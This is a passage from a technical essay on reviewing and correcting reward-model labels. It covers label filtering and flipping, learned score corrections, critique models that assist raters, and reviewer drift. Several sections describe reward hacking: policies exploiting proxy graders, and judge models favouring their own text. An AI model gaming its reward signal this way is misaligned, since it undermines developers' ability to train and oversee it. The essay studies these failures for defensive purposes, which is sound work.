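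Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, therefore train two reward models together. For each batch of pairs, each model selects the 70% or 80% with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on that selection. The researchers also sort the pairs from easy to hard so that the models learn at a similar pace. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank two answers correctly, after training on Anthropic's dataset with some labels flipped at random.

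| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Sorted pairs, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filter each other's data | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Self-filtering does worse than sorting without a filter, which supports using a second model. But the full method's advantage over standard training is largest, at 11 points, when no flipped labels are added. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original labels already contain many errors. Sorting the pairs also accounts for 7 of the 11 points, so the gain in the table comes only partly from removing wrong labels.

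The two-model method detects wrong labels modestly better than a standard reward model. When 40% of labels were flipped, 83% of the pairs in its highest-loss 40% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for the standard model.

A second filter compares each label with the labels on similar texts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches labels to the reward model's predictions but leaves out a set share of the data. It drops the pairs that are hardest to match, which are those whose labels clash with the predictions for similar texts. The best share to leave out is roughly the share of wrong labels, which a developer would have to estimate.

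Their method, SelectiveRM, reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another, again with artificially flipped labels. The best competing method reached 0.066 and 0.062, so the gain over it is small. SelectiveRM doesn't require clean labels, but it uses an existing reward model to measure similarity, and any preference for length in that model could carry over.

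Pan and colleagues warn that SelectiveRM may fail if an adversary makes wrong labels follow a systematic pattern. Hasty raters could easily produce such a pattern without an adversary. In the earlier dataset of 100 pairs, the longer answer wins 80 times and all 30 wrong labels favour it. The 20 votes for shorter answers are therefore all correct, but they clash with the general pattern. If the reward models have learned to predict labels from length, a filter that removes the worst-fitting 20% will remove those 20. The 80 labels left all favour the longer answer, and 30 of them are wrong, so the error rate rises from 30% to 37.5%.

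A second reward model doesn't help here, because it learns the same pattern from the same labels. Both filters work better on random errors, which collecting more quick labels would often average out anyway.

### Flipping labels

Flipping a label makes sense if the reviewer gives it a more than 50% chance of being wrong. Flipping also keeps the pair in the dataset, which is useful when most of the disputed labels are backwards.

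In an early version of this approach, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each training pair, they averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average despite having trained on the opposite label. A new reward model trained only on the fifth of pairs with the lowest averages did worse than chance on validation pairs, but it did much better when the researchers flipped those labels before training.

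They also compared the original validation labels with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, 54% of pairs with a gap near zero, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gap. GPT-4 would therefore have reversed 84% of the labels that the ten models' scores most strongly contradicted.

This is reasonable evidence that the vote finds many bad labels, but GPT-4 isn't a neutral check on a preference for length. Pan and colleagues note that language-model judges often favour wordy answers, even when those answers contain errors. A vote among ten models trained on the same labels can also override the labels of a careful minority. In the 100-pair example, flipping the worst-fitting fifth would reverse the 20 correct labels favouring shorter answers and raise the number of wrong labels from 30 to 50.

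Wang and colleagues also require larger score gaps on pairs where the ten models agree strongly. If all ten have learned to score longer responses higher, this reinforces their shared mistake.

### Adding labels that people have checked

More recent work combines flipping with careful human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and curated them in two stages, keeping 26 million.

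In the first stage, human annotators checked a relatively small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models for other tasks, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers then tested the current reward model on these human-checked labels and looked for unchecked pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. Several language models labelled these new pairs after seeing examples of the human labels. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

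The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One filter kept any pair whose existing label agreed with the current reward model and sent the rest to the language models to be rechecked. A second filter used a separate reward model trained only on human-checked labels. It kept a pair if the label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the main reward model.

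Liu and colleagues then tried to recover some of the 14 million discarded pairs by flipping their labels. Adding flipped pairs raised the average score of their best 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6 across seven benchmarks. The improvement suggests that many of the discarded labels were backwards, though the flipped pairs also gave the model more data to learn from.

The most useful results for designing a reviewer come from two smaller experiments on the first round of the first stage. In one, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding human filtering raised it by 2.3. In the other, which started from a reward model that scored 71.0, the same annotators worked with different amounts of help.

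| What the annotators had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on these subsets before the labels were corrected differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is well outside that range. Human judgement alone added little in this experiment. Most of the benefit came after annotators could look things up, which fits the idea that their errors were partly factual. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra evidence from the effect of the extra time spent using it. The language models that helped the annotators may also have influenced their choices.

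There is also some evidence about style, where raters are likely to share a bias. In the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the worse answer has the more attractive style. An earlier Skywork reward model scored 49.3% on this part. The new one, built on a base model of the same size, scored 86.5%, or 93.5% with the flipped pairs. The newer models also trained on far more data, so the gain can't all be due to careful human labels. But more unchecked data probably wouldn't have produced the same gain, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an earlier version didn't improve it over the model it started from.

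A developer can also train first on a large machine-labelled set, for one pass, and then on a smaller set of trusted human labels. Soft targets suit the second phase. A target of 0.999 for a checked preference limits the reward gap between the two answers to 6.9 points, and a target of 0.5 means the answers are equally good. Developers should be cautious about moving human labels out of the trusted set whenever an ensemble disagrees with them, because those labels may be the ones that correct the ensemble.

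Skywork's first automatic filter has a related weakness because it keeps a pair without further checking whenever the label matches the reward model's output. It therefore misses any mistake that the raters and the reward model share. To catch these mistakes, some of the human checks should go to a random sample of the pairs where the label and the reward model match.

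## Adding a second look when answers are scored or rated

A policy in training writes answers that no rater has seen, so corrected labels help with these answers only to the extent that the reward model generalises from the labels. A reviewer can correct the scores of the new answers directly. It can also show raters a criticism or some evidence before they choose, which improves the labels and leaves the decision to a person.

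### Adding a correction to the score

The corrected score of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) + g(x, y)

Here r is the score that the reward model learned from quick judgements. The developer learns the correction g from considered judgements, for example ratings from people given half an hour and a list of typical fees. In the mortgage example, g has to raise A's score by 1.79 relative to B's, which moves the gap from −0.41 to 1.39. Quick ratings already contain a lot of information about grammar, relevance and tone, so g only has to correct the errors people make when they rate in haste. Learning g may therefore take far fewer examples than training a new reward model on considered judgements.

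It may still take more data than the developer has. Suppose a pair of pension answers also has a gap of −0.41, but only five people have studied it carefully, and four of them choose A. Taken at face value, the correction would be the full 1.79. But if careful raters agreed with the quick ones and chose A only 40% of the time, five of them would still produce four or more votes for A about 9% of the time. Across 50 such topics, about four would seem to need a large correction by chance. If all five had chosen A, the observed correction would be infinite.

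The usual remedy is to keep only part of the observed correction:

g = observed correction × V/(V + s²)

V is the variance of the true corrections across topics, and s is the standard error of the observed correction. With few judgements, s is large, so g stays near zero. The table assumes that V = 1 and that the quick score is exact.

| Considered judgements | Choosing A | Part of the correction kept | Corrected gap | A's share |
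|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | −0.41 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 44% | 0.39 | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 76% | 0.96 | 72% |
| 100 | 80 | 94% | 1.28 | 78% |

Shrinking the correction matters more once a policy trains on the result, because the policy will favour any answer whose correction is too high by chance. With the stronger optimisation used earlier (λ = 0.25), the full correction from five people would make the policy give A 99.6% of the time. The shrunken correction reduces this to 83%, which is still high for a correction based on five people.

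If g is a neural network, adding g²/(2V) to the summed loss has roughly the same effect. The penalty should also cover answers that nobody has studied, such as a random sample of the policy's answers, because otherwise nothing limits the network's corrections to them.

Where the correction g is zero, the policy trains on the quick raters' full bias, so zero isn't a neutral starting point. If careful judgements on 20 other topics show that quick raters overrate long answers by about 1.2 points, it makes more sense to shrink the pension correction towards 1.2 than towards zero.

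### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to learn a correction, g, that is added to a hand-written reward function. Such functions often reward the wrong thing. For example, a driving system rewarded for average speed may block motorway on-ramps. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a safe reference policy, uses them to update g, and repeats.

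The loss has three parts:

loss = preference loss of (r + g)
 + a × average of g² for both options, on pairs that r ranks correctly
 + b × average of g² for the preferred option, on pairs that r ranks wrongly

The numbers a and b set the strength of the penalties. The a term leaves r unchanged where it already agrees with the preference. Where r ranks the options wrongly, a developer could either raise the better option's score or lower the worse one's. The b term penalises changes to the preferred option's score, so g lowers the other one.

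The choice between raising A and lowering B also affects other answers. Suppose A scores 0, B scores 0.41, and a third answer C, which explains the fees even better than A, scores 0.9. Raising A by 1.79 would put it above C as well as B, whereas lowering B by 1.79 would leave C on top. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer lowering because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that the reward function overrates, such as a long, confident answer that leaves out the fees.

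On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and it needed substantially fewer preferences. But a program generated those preferences from a known true reward with Bradley-Terry noise, so they had no systematic error, and the tasks involved sequences of actions rather than written answers. The result supports correcting an existing reward when the new judgements are good, but it can't establish how many careful human ratings a language model would need.

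Unlike the shrinkage in the table, the penalties hold g near zero where r agrees with the preferences, however many preferences there are, and they apply only to behaviour that someone has compared. They rely on the assumption that a correct ranking means a correct score, which isn't always true. When random flips shrank the mortgage gap from 1.39 to 0.75, A still ranked first, so the a term would penalise g for restoring the gap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken both penalties over successive rounds, partly to guard against failures like this.

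### Reward models that read the answers again

Some newer reward models write an analysis before giving a verdict, which allows for a second look. Most of them work like a second-stage reviewer but learn from different data.

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a two-turn model called Branch-and-Rethink. They argue that judging every aspect of an answer in a single pass spreads attention too thinly. In the first turn, the model picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and sketches possible problems with each answer. In the second, it re-reads the answers for those problems and chooses a winner. A fixed order of priorities guides the choice, so on questions where accuracy is critical, correctness comes before clarity. For the mortgage pair, the model might pick accuracy in the first turn and note that B never mentions costs, then check in the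 second whether that omission changes the advice.

The training signal is simple. The model loses 10 points if its verdict differs from the human label and 100 if its output breaks the required format. Jiao and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 kinds of real-world task. It averaged 84.2%, against 81.7% for the best earlier model in their comparison, which had 32 billion parameters. They also trained versions with parts missing:

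| Version (14 billion parameters) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both turns | 84.2% |
| Both sets of instructions in a single turn | 83.3% |
| Two turns, but the second is only told to re-evaluate | 82.5% |
| First turn only | 81.7% |

The separate second turn therefore adds about one point. A second look with nothing particular to check did worse than one well-directed look, and the 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Developers designing a reviewer should probably spend more effort on telling it what to look for than on making it read twice.

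*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model judge its own analyses. The model writes eight analyses of the same pair of answers, each with a verdict, and picks the one it generated with the most confidence as an anchor. It then compares each of the other seven with the anchor. The final verdict is the majority verdict among the analyses that beat the anchor. The anchor's own verdict is counted only if there is a tie or no analysis beats it.

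To teach the model which analyses are good, Qin and colleagues collected cases in which some of its verdicts matched the human label and others didn't. They paired an analysis that led to the labelled answer with one that didn't, and marked the first as better. These pairs made up about a fifth of the training data, and the rest were ordinary preference pairs.

Extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 76.4% on four benchmarks, while an ordinary version that took a majority vote of 15 verdicts averaged 73.6% using roughly the same amount of computation. After training, swapping the order of the answers changed fewer verdicts. Across five benchmarks, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 54.3% to 64.5%.

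The order of the answers still has a large effect on some data. On PPE-Preference, which contains people's choices from unfiltered chatbot conversations, the model was right 64.2% of the time overall but right in both orders only 51.7% of the time. If the sample for the order test was typical, the model's verdict changed with the order on about a quarter of the pairs.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, which keeps the numerical score but writes a critique of each answer first and uses it when scoring. To make training examples, a 70-billion-parameter language model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a mark out of ten. Yu and colleagues keep a preference pair only if the chosen answer's average mark is higher than the rejected one's. The language model then summarises the critiques or selects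 the best two.

On RewardBench, the version of Critic-RM that selects critiques scored 90.5%, compared with 86.4% for a standard reward model trained on the same pairs. It also beat the standard model by 1.1 to 4.6 points on three datasets unlike its training data. When each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from a policy, Critic-RM's picks were better. Critic-RM needed only 10% of the labels to beat the standard model, which is the most useful finding for a developer with few slow judgements.

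### Better reading, same labels

All three models may analyze answers more carefully than an ordinary reward model, but their training rewards them for agreeing with the original labels. If quick raters share an error, training still rewards the models for repeating it, even after a longer analysis.

For the mortgage pair, quick raters prefer B 60% of the time. Under Branch-and-Rethink's reward, a verdict for A therefore loses an average of 6 points and a verdict for B loses 4, so a model does better by choosing B even when its analysis identifies the missing fees. If the labels came from raters who had time and a list of fees, 80% of whom prefer A, a verdict for A would lose an average of 2 points and a verdict for B would lose 8. The same two-turn procedure would then train the model to choose A.

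ReflectRM grades analyses in a way that has the same problem, because it defines a "better" analysis as one whose verdict matches the human label. Qin and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for succinct replies. Both answers agree to be brief, and one then asks how it can help. The human label ranks the answer with the question higher. The model's most confident analysis picks the shorter reply because the user asked for nothing more. The self-reflection step overrules that analysis, citing the other answer's "proactive engagement". The paper presents this as a corrected oversight, but the overruled analysis seems just as reasonable, and its clearest fault is that it disagreed with the label.

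Critic-RM's filter is a little different because it can remove bad labels. If the rater chose B but the language model's critiques mark it down for leaving out the fees, the filter drops the pair from the training data. The pair stays if the critiques praise B's thoroughness, as the rater did. The filter therefore removes a rater's mistake only when the language model doesn't make the same one. It also discards disagreements that a developer might want to send to a careful human.

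The extra reasoning can still help. A language model has already learned a lot about mortgages before it is trained on any preference labels, and on pairs where the raters were right, training rewards it for using that knowledge. It may then use that knowledge on other pairs too. The results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell substance from style, suggest that this happens. Branch-and-Rethink scored 85.9%, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 70.9%.

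But better labels can produce similar results without a second look. Skywork's later reward model, trained partly on carefully checked labels, scores each answer in one step. It did about as well as the second-look approach on the hardest part of RM-Bench, though with far more training data.

These approaches are easy to combine. Branch-and-Rethink's reward needs only a final label, so a developer could train the model first on plentiful quick labels, then on considered ones. The difficulty is getting enough considered labels, since a developer may have only a few hundred, while ReflectRM used about 13,700 preference pairs.

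### Learning from an expert's written feedback

An expert who spends half an hour on an answer can explain what is wrong with it, but a score or a preference leaves out most of that explanation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) test how much a reward model can learn from the explanation.

One method starts with a weak language model that grades answers, called the proxy reward. The policy trains on the proxy's grades until those grades diverge from an expert's opinion. The expert then writes feedback on the policy's latest answers, the proxy learns from it, and training resumes.

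The expert in these experiments is another AI system. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. In both cases the policy and the proxy began as the same model. Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 samples, to find the best achievable improvement. They then measured how much of it each method recovered with fewer expert scores.

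| How the proxy learns from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 8% | 39% |
| From a grading guide based on the feedback | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer samples | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on the written feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on more of it | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

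The first row is a baseline in which the expert only helped decide when to stop. For research plans, the grading guide did no better than this baseline, so its 30-fold saving isn't worth much. Fine-tuning clearly helped on both tasks.

A proxy trained on as many samples as the last row used, but only on the expert's scores for the stories and not the written reasons, was much easier to exploit. Within 200 steps of each update, the policy's proxy score was rising while the expert's score fell. A proxy that learned only from the written feedback did about as well as one that also had the scores. This suggests asking human raters to explain their slow judgements, though their reasons may be shorter and less consistent than an AI system's.

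### Stopping before the policy exploits the proxy

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so they tried to catch it early when the proxy used a grading guide. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 new answers. If the average score had dropped by one standard deviation or more, training stopped and the proxy got a new guide. These checks and the choice between guides used most of the expert's samples. The fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps.

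Updating the proxy on the policy's latest answers was important. In one test, the story policy was retrained from the beginning using proxies saved from different rounds. Proxies updated with feedback on later answers recovered the full improvement, but the proxy trained only on the original policy's answers did not. This is another reason to collect considered judgements of each new policy's answers.

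For the grading guides, choosing answers where the proxy's rating was uncertain, or differed most from the expert's, worked no better than choosing at random. Developers also need random samples to estimate averages, so they may have little reason to give them up.

The savings are large only compared with 100,000 expert grades. The smallest fine-tuning run began with 3,000 pieces of feedback and added 1,500 at each update. If each piece took half an hour, a human expert would need 1,500 hours for the first batch alone. Fine-tuning on a small batch also made the proxy agree less with the expert at first. It is unclear how well the exact figures would generalize, because they come from two tasks with one or two runs per method.

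### Showing raters a critique

A reviewer can also leave the scores alone and help the raters, for instance by pointing out that answer B never mentions the fees. This avoids much of the charge of paternalism, as long as the raters still decide for themselves.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find more flaws than they found on their own, including ones that human writers had added to mislead readers. But the measurements suggested that models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques, so a rater shouldn't take a lack of criticism as a sign that an answer is sound.

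Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and that people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. This is good evidence that ordinary ratings can miss errors that a second look would find.

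CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones. So people contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, and a critic helps only if raters do this.

A critic can make labels better or worse, depending on how raters use its warnings. Suppose 20 of 100 financial answers leave out an important cost. Quick raters working alone miss 12 of the 20 and make no other mistakes. A critic flags 16 of the 20, but also 16 of the 80 good answers. If raters believe every warning and look no further, they make 20 mistakes, 4 from missed omissions and 16 from false alarms. If they instead check the warnings, keeping all the correct ones and rejecting three quarters of the false ones, they make 8.

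*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the same warning about persuasive explanations. A rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer may always defer to the assistant, which would leave little reason to have a human rater.

### Evidence works better than a verdict

Another Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested which kinds of help lead to this problem. It had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality human raters had already given each sentence a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. The AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

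The assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without help and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the assistant decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest.

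Jain and colleagues then varied how much of the assistant's work people saw. Showing its explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this evidence, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the assistant still handled the same confident cases, people must have been right on about 85% of the other 280, up from 71.3%.

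Those 280 sentences are a hard test because the assistant's verdict was wrong on about 111 of them. Raters who always followed it would have dropped from 71.3% to 60.5% accuracy, and those who followed it at random half the time would have dropped to about 66%. The assistant's evidence was still useful on these sentences, even though its verdicts were less accurate than the raters' own.

When only doubtful cases go to people, the assistant's confident mistakes go uncorrected, and the overall accuracy doesn't show this. The assistant made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences where it was confident. No human saw these, so they made up about three quarters of the mistakes left in the best version. Human raters should therefore also check a random sample of the confident cases, as with Skywork's first automatic filter.

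Assistance also became less useful as raters got better at the task. Even the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed raters towards an answer began to do harm. A trial with new raters may therefore overstate how much experienced raters would gain, and a developer would need to repeat it from time to time.

The study was about factual claims, which raters could compare with a source. Quotations can show that refinancing has fees, but not whether a borrower would prefer a detailed answer. For preference pairs, this suggests showing raters a list of typical fees beside the two answers, without saying which is better, and letting them judge tone and length themselves.

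Asking raters to choose before showing them any of this also helps. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide first. Recording raters' choices before and after they see the evidence would give the developer a quick judgement and a considered one from the same person on the same pair. Some people will stick with their first choice to seem consistent, so the number of changes may understate the effect of the evidence. But the developer needs these paired ratings to train g, and they are otherwise scarce.

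## How a reviewer drifts from the raters

Paired quick and considered judgements show how well a reviewer matches careful raters when the developer collects the judgements, but the match can worsen later. Drift is a growing gap between the reviewer's verdicts and the considered judgements of the raters whose labels it corrects. It can come from the reviewer's own preferences, weak performance on close pairs, a policy that exploits the reviewer's errors, retraining on the reviewer's verdicts, or changes in the raters' views.

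### Why disagreeing with quick ratings isn't drift

In the mortgage example, hasty raters choose A 40% of the time, and raters who have worked through the fees choose it 80% of the time. Drift is the reviewer's distance from the second group, because a reviewer that always matched the quick ratings would correct nothing. A reviewer that gives A 80% hasn't drifted, even though it is 40 points away from the quick ratings. If a later version gives A 95%, it has drifted by 15 points.

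Counting overturns doesn't reveal drift either. Suppose a reviewer overturns 100 labels in spring and 100 in autumn. On a careful second look, raters accept 75 of the spring overturns but only 45 of the autumn ones. The count is the same, but by autumn the reviewer is introducing more errors than it corrects.

The considered judgements have to be newly collected, because a reviewer may match the ones it trained on well and still do badly elsewhere. The old judgements also cover an earlier policy's answers and record what raters thought at the time.

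Disagreement between models and people is hard to interpret without considered judgements. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small open reward model before and after it trained on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. After training, the model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of pairs. This included 18% of pairs where it had also disagreed with the human label before training, and 8% where it had agreed.

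The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answers were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked the human way all along, but on only 34% of those where the reward model kept resisting. (GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of all pairs, so these rates can only describe the rest.)

In a study by Revel and colleagues, two separately trained models tended to disagree with people about the same pairs. Perhaps the raters made mistakes that both models avoided, or perhaps the models share a preference that the raters don't have. When the researchers read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the two answers apart, which suggests that many of the labels are noisy. But they treated the original labels as the truth and collected no considered judgements, so the study can't show how often the models were right. Both models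 are old, but the same ambiguity applies to newer ones. If a reviewer and a reward model both disagree with a rater, that is only weak evidence that the rater was wrong.

### A taste for text like its own

Language models that judge answers often favour their own, a bias called self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. They compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer, so a model couldn't look biased just because it wrote better answers.

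All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B (0.32). These figures slightly overstate the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other answers down. If all eight were equally biased, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 places.

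A simple count of wins would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges also ranked it first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30% of its rivals, yet still ranked it 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

When the judges knew who had written each answer, the bias fell by less than a tenth of a place, so most of the bias must come from the text. Removing the grading criteria made little difference. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their physician review, so the results measure how far each model departs from other models, not from doctors.

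A stricter test uses criteria that a program can check, so passing a failed answer is clearly an error. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges could be over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of other models. The ratio is this high partly because GPT-5 seldom passed other models' failed answers, since 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. A model that misreads a problem when writing code may well misread it the same way when checking the code. A policy built from the same model as its reviewer could then make the same mistakes that the reviewer misses. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

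Not every judge has this bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) saw no sign of it between two model families when the judges followed a rubric, though it tested only one model from each. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one dataset, so some judges underrate their own answers. A developer therefore has to measure the bias of the particular reviewer being used.

Self-preference matters less in training than these figures suggest, because both answers in a preference pair usually come from the same policy, and any bonus the reviewer gives equally to both cancels out. But some answers resemble the reviewer's writing more than others, and training pushes the policy towards those. A developer might notice answers on unrelated topics starting to share phrases and layout, or answers getting steadily longer.

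Length is a particular worry because a reviewer that favors longer answers would share the hasty raters' bias. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it, though longer answers may also be more complete.

### Preference leakage between related models

A reviewer can also favour a policy that learned from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, then had the two large models compare the trained copies.

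Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 62% of wins and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the score is 24%. The actual score was 23.6%. It depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the answer-writing model to the judge | Leakage score |
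|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% |

Leakage isn't universal, since the leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was about zero. In another test, the large models supplied only preference labels, and the student trained on those with DPO. The score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. This setup is the closest to a reviewer's role, and it suggests that a student picks up much less of a model's preferences from its labels than from its written answers.

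The judges were bad at recognising their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained for the task could tell three students apart 82% of the time. Asking a reviewer whether it is related to a policy is therefore unlikely to reveal the bias. Paraphrasing the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style accounts for much of the bias.

These models are a couple of generations old. In the newer medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family's two models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from favoring the family's other model.

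### Least reliable on close pairs

Developers need a reviewer most for pairs that people can't judge at a glance, and its verdicts may be least reliable on those. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices with human choices in two pilots of 200 pairs. The pairs were AI-generated videos with sound, which are very different from written answers. Gemini agreed with people on 80% of the easy pairs, in which different generators had made clips of clearly different quality, and on 60% of the hard pairs, in which one generator had made both clips from the same prompt.

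With only 200 pairs, the true rate for hard pairs could be from about 53% to 67%. Noise in the human labels may explain part of the disagreement. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, even a reviewer that always picks the majority's favourite will match one person's label only 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues later trained a model on human labels for thousands of hard pairs, and it was only 66% accurate on 250 new ones. That could be because the labels were noisy or because the model hadn't learned the task very well.

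With written claims, the fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues tested had a similar weakness on the sentences where it was least confident.

An average can hide this weakness. If the reviewer agrees with the raters on 80% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones, and four fifths of the pairs are easy, its average agreement is 76%. As a policy improves, its bad answers become rarer, so more pairs are probably close. If only a fifth of the pairs are easy, average agreement drops to 64%, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

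Signs of drift include overturns that cluster on pairs of nearly equal answers and verdicts that change when the developer swaps the answers or reruns the reviewer. Huang and colleagues responded by having people make the final choice and using Gemini only to write explanations. They kept an explanation only if its verdict and its scores on the relevant criteria agreed with the human annotation. Fewer than half passed (4,436 of 9,146). Those probably came from the easier of the hard pairs, so the filtered set may contain too few of the closest calls.

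### A policy that exploits the reviewer's errors

A policy that trains on a reviewer's scores will produce more of whatever the reviewer overrates. Suppose a reviewer gives top marks to mortgage answers that list the fees, but can't tell when the fees are invented. If one in 1,000 answers from the starting model contains invented fees, this blind spot barely affects the reviewer's measured accuracy. But best-of-N selection will pick such an answer if no other candidate scores as high, and the chance that one appears rises from 1.6% with 16 candidates to 63% with 1,000.

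Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 using a fixed reward model in place of people. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they found that true reward at first grows with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. Past some point, true reward declines while the score the policy trains on keeps rising.

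The newer paper asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In its idealised model, where true rewards follow a normal distribution, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the results closely matched the predicted growth with M.

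The formula is a reason for caution with corrections learned from little data. With p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3 for 300,000 quick comparisons and 6.0 for 200 considered ones, so a correction learned from the 200 would support less than half as much movement away from the starting model. The difference is greater with a smaller p.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the harm from errors depends on whether they favour the kinds of answer that optimisation finds, so true quality doesn't have to rise and then fall.

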